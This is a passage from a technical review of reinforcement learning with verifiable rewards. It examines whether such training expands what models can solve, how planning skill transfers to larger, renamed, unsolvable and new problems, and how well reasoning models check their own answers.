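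Guessing is much less of a concern in programming, because programs have to pass tests. Wen and colleagues found that two RLVR-trained models beat the distilled model they were trained from on most versions of a competitive programming benchmark, even at large *k*. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite on programming with other models, so the result seems to depend on the training recipe as well as the task.

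### Can training leave the base model's support?

The reweighting formula implies that RLVR cannot leave the base model's support, the set of answers to which the base model gives any probability. Some researchers treat this as a limit on RLVR. However, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash* that a standard language model gives every answer some probability, however small, so the principle places no limit on what training can reach. It is more useful to ask whether correct answers are common enough to turn up in a realistic number of samples.

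NVIDIA's researchers argued that earlier RLVR runs had been too short and too narrow to answer this question. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes their alternative, prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL). They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Whenever progress stalled, they replaced the reference model in the penalty with a recent copy of the model being trained, as DeepSeek had done for R1-Zero. Accuracy rose by 14.7 points on mathematics and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning the answer format, because the starting model often put its answers in the wrong kind of marker. The report does not compare the starting and trained models at large *k*.

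Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on the NVIDIA model, made that comparison with up to 16,384 attempts per question. The second version of the model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed 175 that the starting model had solved. Chance would move some questions in each direction, but not this unevenly. On difficult graph-colouring puzzles, the trained model's first attempt was right 96% of the time, against 12% for the starting model, yet both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On a few kinds of puzzle, the trained model kept its advantage even with many attempts.

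The losses were smaller in larger models. One 14-billion-parameter model gained 16 questions and lost 23. In a separate comparison, the researchers trained the same seven-billion-parameter base model on the same problems in two ways. Fine-tuning on worked examples caused no net loss of coverage on any of six benchmarks, while RLVR reduced coverage on four, so the data did not cause the loss. Longer training did not remove the limit either. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that after thousands of steps, the gains from ProRL shrank and performance sometimes got worse.

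### Studies in which the boundary moved

If a model fails every attempt at a problem, GRPO gets no signal from it. To address this, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find the problems at the edge of its ability. A stronger model wrote worked solutions to between 20 and 43 of these, and the student trained on these solutions before a round of GRPO. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than for the base models, while ordinary RLVR had lowered it by 0.5.

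This shows that the boundary can move, but not that a verifier's verdicts alone can move it, because the worked solutions add a small amount of distillation. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues trusted to judge mathematical reasoning, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts. The test conditions may have held it back, in which case some of the improvement could come from adapting to them.

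Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, offer cleaner evidence that RLVR can build something the base model lacked. They trained a small transformer from scratch on an artificial language, so they knew exactly what it had seen. The language's rules replace short strings with single letters, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They pretrained the model on examples that applied one rule at a time, then rewarded it for reducing a long string to a target letter within 256 tokens. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens, so the model needed shortcuts such as turning "bae" directly into "a".

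On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After GRPO, the model could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. It first became better at applying single rules, then combined them into valid shortcuts and reused those on new problems. The reward did not check intermediate steps, so invalid shortcuts could have earned it too. Fine-tuning on successful answers alone produced many invalid shortcuts because it trained the model to copy everything in an answer that happened to succeed. GRPO also made steps that were common in failures less likely, which removed most of the invalid shortcuts.

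The same thing happened when the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits. It learned a shortcut that training had never required and applied it correctly in seven of nine circuits. But these problems were hard because of the token limit. The model already knew each rule and might have solved them with a higher limit. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore show that training can do more than reweight complete answers, because it can combine known steps into procedures that the base model almost never produces. They do not show that it can discover unfamiliar kinds of steps. The shortcuts also depended on pretraining, and never became established when it contained few chains of reductions.

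### Where coverage is lost

Problem B in the worked example is typical of the problems a model gets worse at solving after verifier training. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. Overall, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, and pass@256 fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.3%. But on problems that the base model solved between about 0.2% and 10% of the time, pass@256 fell by 39 points.

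Zhou attributes the loss to a lack of correct answers to learn from. Many groups of answers to these problems contain no correct one, so training on them does nothing to preserve the rare solution. Updates from easier problems change the same weights and make the model's answers less varied. The rare solution can therefore disappear before training has sampled it often enough to reinforce it.

A simple change prevented most of the damage. When the base model failed all eight sampled attempts at a problem, Zhou replaced the reward on that problem with a penalty for moving away from the base model. Pass@1 then reached 29.0% and pass@256 reached 73.0%, both higher than with ordinary GRPO. Stopping an ordinary run at step 300 of 1,000 gave the same pass@1 as the full run and a higher pass@256, but Zhou tried this only once. The study is a workshop paper and covers only one base model.

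Overall pass@256 can fall even when a model has learned to solve new problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during standard RLVR and found that some became solvable for the first time while others stopped being solvable.

### Steering a base model into reasoning

Researchers can also look for the ability inside the base model rather than in its samples. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) sorted the sentences that reasoning models write into 5 to 15 kinds of behaviour, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each kind, they found a direction in the base model's activations that induced it. The base model then wrote the answers. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, the reasoning model's activations determined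 which behaviour to induce in the base model.

For four models trained with reinforcement learning, steering the base model recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models, though only about 5% to 12% of tokens were steered. Steering in random directions made the base model worse. For four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the method recovered only 11% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while distillation installs new ones. This fits the contrast Yue and colleagues found using a quite different method.

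However, the reasoning model ran alongside the base model and determined when to steer it, and knowing when to check or backtrack may be a large part of being good at mathematics. On the two harder test sets, the method also closed only about half of the gap between the base and reasoning versions of the seven- and 32-billion-parameter models. On one of these sets, the largest base model scored 61% alone and 82% with steering, while its reasoning version scored 96%.

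### What a high pass@k is worth

Researchers still disagreed on this question in October 2026, when *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) reviewed the debate. They disagree partly about what should count as an ability. A base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts also produces 255 wrong answers, and something has to pick out the right one. In practice, pass@256 is the score of the base model combined with a perfect verifier, while pass@1 is the score of the model alone. When training raises pass@1 towards pass@256, the model has taken over work that previously required the verifier and hundreds of attempts.

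Making a model more reliable is a large change even if the base model could already produce every correct answer. Turning a success rate of one in 1,000 into reliable success saves about 1,000 attempts per problem and makes the model usable where no checker exists. The benefit compounds in long tasks. Raising accuracy per step from 80% to 99% raises the chance of finishing a task that needs 20 correct steps in a row from about 1% to about 82%.

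Failure at large *k* is also weaker evidence of inability than it seems. Cai and colleagues calculate that 256 failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 1.2%. If a model seems to have gained or lost the ability to solve a problem, its success rate may only have risen above or fallen below what the test can detect.

All the language models in these studies have open weights and at most 32 billion parameters. The companies with the strongest models do not release their base models, so outsiders cannot run the same comparison on them. In 2026, AI systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades. A few hundred samples from a base model would be very unlikely to contain such proofs, so the ceilings measured in small models should not be read as limits on larger systems. The proofs do not show that RLVR supplied the missing ability, because better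 pretraining, distillation from earlier models and long searches with outside checkers could each have contributed.

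## Does the learned competence carry over to problems the verifier never scored?

Most comparisons of base and trained models use the kinds of problems that appeared in training. Training on a verifier's rewards would be more useful if the resulting ability carried over to problems that are larger, use unfamiliar names, follow different rules, or have no checker. Planning suits such tests because researchers can change the size, names or rules separately and still check every plan with VAL. Tests of commercial models are less precise because developers seldom disclose their training problems.

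### Larger problems

PlanBench's standard set contains 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 steps. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview solved 97.8% of them, compared with 62.6% for the best ordinary language model. On 110 larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps, o1-preview solved only 23.6%. A constant error rate per step can't explain this drop, because even if every small problem had needed only two steps, the same accuracy per step would give 64% on 40-step plans.

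Newer models can solve much larger problems. The Blocksworld tasks that Corrêa and colleagues generated had up to 477 blocks, and some plans exceeded 1,000 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the 45 tasks, while the best conventional planner solved 29.

A long plan can still be easy to find. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on problems where goal blocks lie buried in separate towers and the model has to stack them in order. If goal block *i* has *d*ᵢ blocks on top of it and there are *n* goal blocks, the shortest plan has

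2 Σᵢ *d*ᵢ + 2(*n* − 1)

steps, because it takes two actions to clear each covering block and two to stack each goal block after the first. Three goal blocks under two, three and four others need 18 + 4 = 22 steps. The model solved instances with more than 100 goal blocks, but the same routine works at any size and requires no search.

When the researchers put two goal blocks in each tower, so that clearing and stacking interfered with each other, the model still solved about 58% of problems. The share it solved with a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%. (The paper also describes the model's successful plans on the simpler problems as optimal, which is hard to reconcile with the 21%.)

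Results across domains also suggest that tasks are easier when a simple routine solves them. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 of Corrêa and colleagues' tasks in Spanner, where plans are repetitive. In Sokoban it solved only 15 of 45, while the best conventional planner solved 22.

### Renamed problems

VAL accepts the same plans whatever the blocks and actions are called, and renaming them would not affect a network that had fully absorbed the rules either. On PlanBench, o1-preview scored 97.8% with ordinary names, 52.8% with misleading names and 37.3% with random strings as names. Earlier models had scored below 5% with misleading names. Kambhampati and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 scored 97% with ordinary names and 42.6% with misleading ones.

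In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed a growing share of the words that describe facts in Blocksworld, while leaving the possible states and the shortest plans unchanged. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% when all of these words were renamed. The language model never refused to answer, and the additional failures came from malformed or impossible actions, so some of the model's grasp of the preconditions depended on familiar words.

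Reasoning models can partly compensate for renaming by writing more. The open model QwQ-32B typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a renamed Blocksworld problem, far more than for an ordinary one, according to *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026). Some models now score near the maximum on PlanBench. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on four PlanBench test sets, two of them obfuscated, while GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%.

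Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in their 360 larger tasks with a random string:

| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini's reasoning text showed that it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone, so memory of similar problems may have helped it there. But its total fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in those four domains and from 141 to 134 in the other four. Recognition therefore does not explain why it kept most of its performance.

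### Problems with no solution

A competent planner should also notice when no plan exists. Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 Blocksworld problems impossible by adding a condition to their goals. o1-preview identified 27 of them as impossible, returned an empty plan for 19, and wrote a full plan for the other 54. When the problems used random names, it identified only 16% of the impossible ones and also declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

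Training on a verifier's rewards may encourage this error. In Belcamino and colleagues' experiment, every training problem had a solution, and stating that no plan exists would have earned a smaller reward than writing a plan that could be carried out but missed the goal. OpenAI may have trained o1 differently.

Later results vary with the task. The 8-puzzle is a 3×3 grid of sliding tiles in which half of all arrangements are unsolvable. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro recognised 97% of unsolvable puzzles and GPT-5.1 98%. They handled only 43.6% and 28.9% of the solvable puzzles correctly, so a tendency to call puzzles unsolvable may have inflated their scores on the unsolvable ones. In addition, counting the pairs of tiles that are out of order is enough to tell whether an 8-puzzle is solvable, and most planning domains have no such shortcut.

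The same paper trained small models to detect unsolvable problems, and some of this ability carried over to kinds of puzzle outside the training data. A four-billion-parameter model improved from 0% to 15.8% on unsolvable 8-puzzles and from 69% to 87% on unsolvable logic-grid puzzles. Less carried over in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which reached only 1% on the 8-puzzles.

In less formal tasks, a model may have to notice that something is missing. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) found that GPT-5 and other models detected explicit conflicts between constraints much more reliably than missing information, which they often invented.

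### New planning domains

Belcamino and colleagues tested whether training on VAL's verdicts carries over to new rules. They trained three versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, using 40,000 problems from ten domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition. The first version learned only by imitating a conventional planner's plans, and the second imitated the same plans in a compact format. The third imitated the compact plans for one pass, then trained on VAL's rewards for another, writing three candidate plans for each problem. They then tested all three on 1,000 new problems from the same ten domains and 500 from two domains absent from training, Rover and Briefcase.

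| Valid plans (%) | Imitation | Imitation, compact format | Compact format, then VAL rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten trained domains | 82.9 | 72.2 | 78.1 |
| Blocksworld | 90 | 4 | 92 |
| Satellite | 16 | 16 | 34 |
| Parking | 56 | 62 | 14 |
| Two new domains | 0 | 0 | 0 |

VAL's rewards raised the share of valid plans in the trained domains from 51.9% to about 80% within half a pass, although each pass took roughly five times as long as a pass of imitation training. They had no measurable effect in the new domains, where all 500 single attempts failed. The true success rate there is probably below 0.6%.

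The failed plans had correct syntax, gave each action the right kinds of object, and seldom broke a precondition. Instead, the model repeated itself or wandered without getting closer to the goal. A rover, for example, can drive back and forth between two places forever without breaking a rule.

This suggests that the model had learned to read an action's preconditions from the prompt and satisfy them, even in an unfamiliar domain. But the versions trained only by imitation failed in the same way, so VAL's rewards can't be the cause. Belcamino and colleagues also based their description of these failures on reading examples and did not count the types of error.

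The ability to choose legal actions that lead to the goal did not carry over. VAL has no method for choosing actions because it only checks finished plans. In a trained domain, the rewards can reinforce a routine that happens to work there, such as clearing every block onto the table. A new domain needs a new routine, which VAL's earlier verdicts don't provide.

Other models show a similar weakness. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) found that small models fine-tuned on a block puzzle usually failed by returning to earlier states. Much larger models did the same in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), which gave them the legal moves at every turn of an 8-puzzle. No model solved any puzzle, and GPT-5-Thinking got stuck in a loop in every trial.

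The zero score in the new domains still doesn't show that all verifier training fails to carry over. The model was tiny by current standards and learned to write plans directly, without first exploring alternatives in reasoning text. Ten domains may also be too few to teach anything general, and the researchers ran each version only once. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which can write tens of thousands of tokens before answering, solved 134 of 180 tasks in the renamed domains it didn't recognise. Only the names in those domains were new, but it had to work from the rules in the prompt.

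*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) used five domains, two of them newly written. The best combination of model and prompting method solved 78% of the solvable tasks. If those tasks were spread evenly across the domains, some of the successes must have come from the new ones, since perfect scores on the other three would give only 60%.

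The models did much worse when they had to act one step at a time through tools, where an impossible action ended the attempt. No combination solved more than 40%. Acting is no harder in principle, because an agent can read the task, write the same plan and carry it out. But the agents often acted without checking the current state, and most failed attempts ended with an action whose preconditions were not met. The ability to write a plan did not reliably carry over to acting, at least in these models, which included the older Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

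In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) also trained a model with rewards based on formal verification, using four planning domains with added safety rules. They report strong generalisation across domains, but define it as success on new problems within the same set of domains.

### From board games to mathematics

Molfetta and colleagues' experiment seems to suggest the opposite, because training on game searches improved a model's mathematics. The training covered Connect4, Domineering, a simplified Othello and Tic-Tac-Chess, but no mathematics. The model wrote its own answer for each position, and a frozen copy of the model, which could also see the search record, supplied the probabilities for it to imitate. The researchers then tested the model on six mathematics benchmarks and 15 other board games.

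Their main control kept the procedure but replaced the search records with moves and short explanations from a simple rule-based player that did no search.

| Model | Maths: before / rule-based player / search | Games won (%): before / rule-based player / search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 / 33.9 / 36.6 | 15 / 35 / 45 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 48.3 / 51.0 / 51.4 | 45 / 45 / 55 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 74.9 / 74.9 / 75.0 | 53.7 / 55.8 / 62.7 |
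| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 / 19.3 / 19.2 | 45 / 50 / 50 |

For the four-billion-parameter model, the control produced 9.8 of the 12.5 points gained in mathematics and 20 of the 30 points gained in games. The search records account for only the remaining 2.7 points in mathematics and 10 in games. The 10-point figure is uncertain because this model's win rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that it played few games.

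Much of the remaining improvement may come from learning how to answer. Qwen3-4B-Base had not been trained to follow instructions, and both kinds of game training taught it to work through a problem and put its final answer in a box. Llama-3.1-8B also started with a low mathematics score, but it had already been trained to follow instructions, and it gained nothing. A control that taught only the answer format would help test this explanation.

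The improvement in games is better evidence that search records teach something transferable, because Qwen3-8B with reasoning on also improved, even though it already made only legal moves. When Molfetta and colleagues added variants with altered rules to the training games, the smaller model's mathematics average rose from 36.6 to 39.2 with the same number of training steps. More variety might also have helped in the planning experiment, although this result does not show that it would.

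### Tasks without a checker

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) tests more cleanly how far mathematical training spreads. It started with a four-billion-parameter model already trained on 14 million examples, so answer format is less likely to explain any gains. It then used RLVR to train separate copies, each in one domain: mathematics, programming, science, instruction following or tool use.

Training on mathematics raised the score on AIME 2024 from 56.0% to 77.7% and the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 42.7% to 58.5%. Training on science raised the GPQA-Diamond score to only 53.8%, perhaps because the questions depend more on reasoning and calculation than on knowledge. Mathematical training barely helped with tool use, where the score stayed at about 50%. Training on tool use raised that score to 59.1%, and merging all five specialists raised it to 61.4%, so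 skills from other areas seemed to help once the model had some practice with tools.

Part of the improvement was not specific to any subject. Training on instruction following raised the AIME score to 67.8%, more than training on programming did. RLVR may therefore improve some general habits of answering as well as skills in the area it rewards.

All these tests have answers that a program can check. They show transfer to tasks that the verifier did not score but could have, which is weaker than transfer to writing, advice or research strategy. Transfer to these areas is harder to measure, because people or another model must do the scoring, and they may favour a confident style. DeepSeek needed further training to turn R1-Zero into a finished product, which is indirect evidence that such transfer is limited.

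Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the gap between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks is growing. There could still be some transfer, since the gap also grows if both improve but performance on verifiable tasks improves faster. In *To Mix or To Merge*, mathematical training added 21.6 points on AIME and less than two on IFBench, a test of following unfamiliar instructions.

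## Can reasoning models check their own work?

When a task has no outside checker, the obvious substitute is self-verification, in which the model judges whether its own answer is right. If training on a verifier's rewards also taught models to judge answers, they could do some of the checking themselves on such tasks. Researchers test this on problems with known answers, where they can grade both the model's solutions and its judgements of them.

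### Self-correction before reasoning models

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again. After two rounds, accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 89.0% for GPT-4 and from 62.0% to 36.5% for Meta's Llama 2. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, and asking the model to review its answer may have led it to choose one of them.

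Earlier papers reported large gains from the same procedure, but they used the answer key to stop the model from revising correct answers. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose to 89.7%. Stechly and colleagues point out that such gains are easy on multiple-choice tests, because a model can find the answer just by not repeating options it has already tried.

In one study, GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds on problems with many possible answers. In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers into an expression equal to 24. In graph colouring, it has to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour.

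| | Solved with one answer (%) | Solved with self-critique (%) | Solved by resampling with a sound verifier (%) | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepted (%) | Right answers GPT-4 rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 28 | 10.4 | 20.7 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 40 | 6.5 | 95.8 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 68 | 18.6 | 15.5 |
| Blocksworld, misleading names | 4 | 0 | 9 | 0.5 | 97.1 |

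Self-critique helped only in ordinary Blocksworld. Resampling, with up to 15 answers per problem, worked better on all four tasks. Telling GPT-4 about its first error raised the score further in Blocksworld and in the Game of 24, where it reached 38%, but not in the other two tasks.

These results are about models from 2023, none of which were reasoning models. They checked their work only when given a second prompt to do so, whereas reasoning models often check theirs within the chain of thought, before answering.

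### Two kinds of wrong verdict

A false acceptance is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, and a false rejection is a right answer that it rejects. The last two columns of the table give their rates. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, combines both errors, so a useless checker can still score well. GPT-4 judged graph colourings with 72.4% accuracy, but 382 of the 500 colourings were wrong, so a program that rejected everything would have scored 76.4%. The 30 colourings that GPT-4 accepted were slightly less likely to be right than the set as a whole, at 17% (five of 30) compared with 24%.

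False acceptances can be damaging when a model has many attempts, as in the Game of 24. GPT-4 accepted about one wrong expression in ten. If its verdicts were independent, it would have an 81% chance of accepting a wrong answer within 15 rounds on a problem it never solved. GPT-4 seldom solved these problems, so most of the answers it accepted would have been wrong.

### What a reward for right answers teaches

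RLVR usually rewards only the final answer, so it strengthens checking only if answers that include checking are right more often. *To Mix or To Merge* examined whether models trained this way also become better judges. It compared nine versions of its four-billion-parameter model: the starting model, the five specialists, and three models that combined the subjects. Each version judged its own answers in mathematics, programming, science and instruction following, once seeing only the final answer and once seeing the whole chain of thought.

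Versions that solved more problems tended to be better at judging from the final answer (a correlation of *r* = 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match) and worse at judging from the chain of thought (*r* = −0.53). The paper interprets the second result as the models getting worse at checking reasoning, but they gave a single verdict on each answer and did not grade the steps.

The first correlation could arise even if judgement did not improve. A checker that accepts every answer becomes more accurate as the solver gets more answers right. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 56% of problems and scored 72.9 at judging its own answers. The version trained on all five subjects at once solved 81% and scored 86.7 at judging. If these scores are percentages of correct verdicts, the starting model beat a checker that accepts everything by about 17 points, and the trained version did so by less than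 6.

The second correlation depends heavily on that same multi-subject version, whose average score with the chain of thought in view was only 58.1. Without that version, the published scores give a correlation of about −0.35, which could easily arise by chance with only eight models. Seeing the reasoning helped most versions overall, and raised the starting model's score from 71.8 to 83.3. The tool-use specialist did best, at 91.1. The paper suggests this is because the specialist was trained to react to the result of each tool call.

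In instruction following, the chain of thought usually made verdicts worse. The paper attributes this to false acceptances, in which the model states an intention in its reasoning, such as writing exactly three bullet points, and the judge accepts the answer without noticing that the model did something else. The paper doesn't report false acceptances and false rejections separately, but its figures suggest that most of the errors were false rejections. The multi-subject version followed about 94% of the instructions correctly but scored only 27.5 as a judge. Even if it accepted every wrong answer, those would account for less than half of its errors.

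### Checking that looks useful

The self-questioning that training encourages need not help a model reach the right answer. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared reasoning models with ordinary ones from the same families, 15 open models in all. GPT-4o labelled 15,282 of their responses for nine behaviours. For each behaviour *b*, the researchers calculated

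lift(*b*) = P(correct | *b* present) − P(correct | *b* absent).

Reasoning models corrected themselves in 21–55% of responses, depending on the test, compared with 3–15% for ordinary models. They also expressed uncertainty and tested alternative hypotheses much more often. For text-only models, the lift was +12 percentage points for self-correction, +1 for testing hypotheses and −14 for expressing uncertainty. It was +80 for matching confidence to the strength of the reasoning, but reasoning models did this no more often than ordinary ones.

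The figure of 80 is probably too high. GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it labelled the responses, so it may have labelled confident text as well founded because the answer was right. The low figure for self-correction understates its usefulness because it comes from comparing different problems. Models correct themselves after making mistakes, and they make more mistakes on hard problems.

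To remove this effect, the researchers sampled eight responses to each of 250 mathematics problems and compared responses to the same problem. For the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, responses with self-correction were right 27 points more often than those without it, compared with 8 points for the ordinary version. Across all the models, when GPT-4o detected at least one failure in the reasoning, responses with self-correction were right 39 points more often. Expressing uncertainty made almost no difference to the reasoning model's accuracy. Reasoning models therefore seem to have learned some real self-correction, along with a habit of expressing doubt that barely affects accuracy.

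These results can't show that self-correction caused the success, or that RLVR taught it. In the OLMo-3 family, the reasoning version already corrected itself in 34.5% of responses after fine-tuning on examples but before any RLVR, while the ordinary version did so in 1.0%.

### Rewarding the verdict itself

Developers can also reward checking directly, since the program that marks an answer can also mark the model's verdict on it. *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents RISE, a method that trains a model to solve problems and check solutions in the same update. In each training step, the model solves a batch of mathematics problems, and a program scores each solution 1 if it is right, −0.5 if it is wrong, and −1 if the answer is not in the required box. The program then puts some of these solutions into new prompts that ask the model for a critique and a score. The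 model earns a reward if its score matches the program's.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 base models and compared them with versions trained with ordinary RLVR on the same problems. The figures are averages over five mathematics tests.

| Model size | Problems solved (%): ordinary / RISE | Own solutions judged correctly (%): ordinary / RISE |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 24.0 / 24.4 | 26.8 / 74.5 |
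| 3 billion | 32.5 / 33.5 | 35.8 / 74.3 |
| 7 billion | 41.7 / 42.9 | 46.6 / 69.2 |

The models trained with ordinary RLVR judged their own solutions only slightly more accurately than if they had accepted every one, which would have given an accuracy equal to the share of problems they solved. The RISE models were much more accurate, but some of the improvement may only reflect a greater readiness to reject. The smallest RISE model solved 24.4% of problems and judged 74.5% of its solutions correctly, while rejecting every solution could have scored almost 76%. On AIME 2024, it solved 2.9% and judged 85.0% correctly, while rejecting everything could have scored about 97%.

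The larger RISE models learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. If they had simply rejected every solution, the three-billion-parameter model would have scored at most about 67% and the seven-billion-parameter model 57%, well below their actual scores. Liu and colleagues do not report false acceptances and false rejections separately, so it is unclear which kind of error remained.

The effect on solving was small, at 0.4 to 1.2 points. The verdicts were more useful for choosing among several attempts. With four attempts per problem, weighting each vote by the model's own verdict beat a plain majority vote by 1.9 points for the largest model, but only 0.2 points for the mid-sized one.

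Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, went further and trained models only to judge solutions, with no reward for solving problems. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a program labelled them right or wrong using the answer key. The researchers discarded problems that the model never solved and built training batches with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so always giving the same verdict would earn only half the possible reward.

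| Model size | Problems solved (%): trained to solve / trained to judge | Average length in tokens: trained to solve / trained to judge | Another model's solutions judged correctly (%): before training / trained to solve / trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2 / 21.7 | 1604 / 1227 | 45.6 / 46.0 / 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 / 29.5 | 3273 / 1936 | 59.8 / 55.2 / 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 / 38.4 | 4458 / 1152 | 64.5 / 68.8 / 69.5 |

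Models trained to judge solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, with shorter reasoning. One plausible explanation is that the most reliable way to judge a solution is to work out the answer, so rewarding correct verdicts indirectly rewards solving. Training to solve improved judging less reliably. The smallest model got no better at judging its own solutions, and the middle model got worse at judging those of another model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. But training the largest model to solve improved its judgement of the other model's solutions almost as much as training it to judge did.

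The researchers also tested whether the model could catch errors while solving a problem. They had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partly finished solutions to 1,545 problems and asked models to continue them. The model trained to judge recovered more often than the one trained to solve, so its checking helped somewhat in its own reasoning.

Alternating between the two kinds of training solved more problems than training only to solve them, by 2.5, 0.9 and 1.4 points from the smallest model to the largest. Chen and colleagues likewise report only accuracy for the verdicts. Both studies used small models on mathematics and based every reward on the answer key, which is less risky than basing rewards on the model's own verdicts.

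### Information that does not reach the answer

A network can choose wrongly even when it contains information that would have corrected its choice. Emami and colleagues found this in language-model planners, and Sandmann and colleagues found it in Leela's chess network.

Probes on reasoning models provide less direct evidence. Nyandwi and colleagues trained probes to predict GPT-4o's behaviour labels from Qwen3-4B's internal activity, and the probes detected several behaviours at better than chance. In the reasoning version, the behaviours that were easiest to detect tended to be those most closely associated with correct answers. But the probes learned to recognise behaviours rather than correctness, so the results don't show that the network represents whether its answer is right.

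Even if a probe could identify a model's wrong answers perfectly, the model would be a good checker only if it used the same information when giving a verdict or deciding whether to revise an answer.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

One problem in Liu and colleagues' paper is to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The seven-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary RLVR answered 222. It then "verified" this by confirming that 222 is divisible by 2 and 3, but a multiple of 30 must also be divisible by 5. The check relied on the same misconception that had produced the answer, so it could not expose the error. The RISE model answered 2220 and checked that it ended in 0.

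Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and a checker rejects 10% of its right answers and accepts 20% of its wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, the checker accepts 63 right ones and 6 wrong ones, so 91% of the answers it accepts are right. Now suppose the 20% was measured on other models' mistakes, and the checker accepts 60% of this model's mistakes because it has the same misconceptions. It then accepts 18 wrong answers along with the 63 right ones, and only 78% of the answers it accepts are right.

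Repeating the check does not solve this problem. If three checks each accept 20% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, all three will accept the same wrong answer only 0.8% of the time. But if they all fail on the same answers, 20% of wrong answers will still pass. An exact verifier such as VAL avoids this problem because it doesn't use the model's weights.

Copies of one model may gain little by criticising each other. In a debate experiment by Huang and colleagues, three copies of GPT-3.5 answered grade-school mathematics problems and then discussed them for two rounds, writing nine responses in all. They reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote among nine separate responses reached 88.2%. The discussion may have done worse because copies that read each other's answers can spread an error, though the experiment didn't measure how often the copies made the same mistakes.

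Training can reduce the overlap if it includes the checker's own mistakes, correctly labeled. RISE models judged their own solutions more accurately than GPT-4o did. When Liu and colleagues trained on verdicts about solutions from a different, fixed model, the trained model's accuracy on its own solutions dropped sharply. So a checker's score on one model's answers is a poor guide to how well it will check another's.

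### Research reports without an answer key

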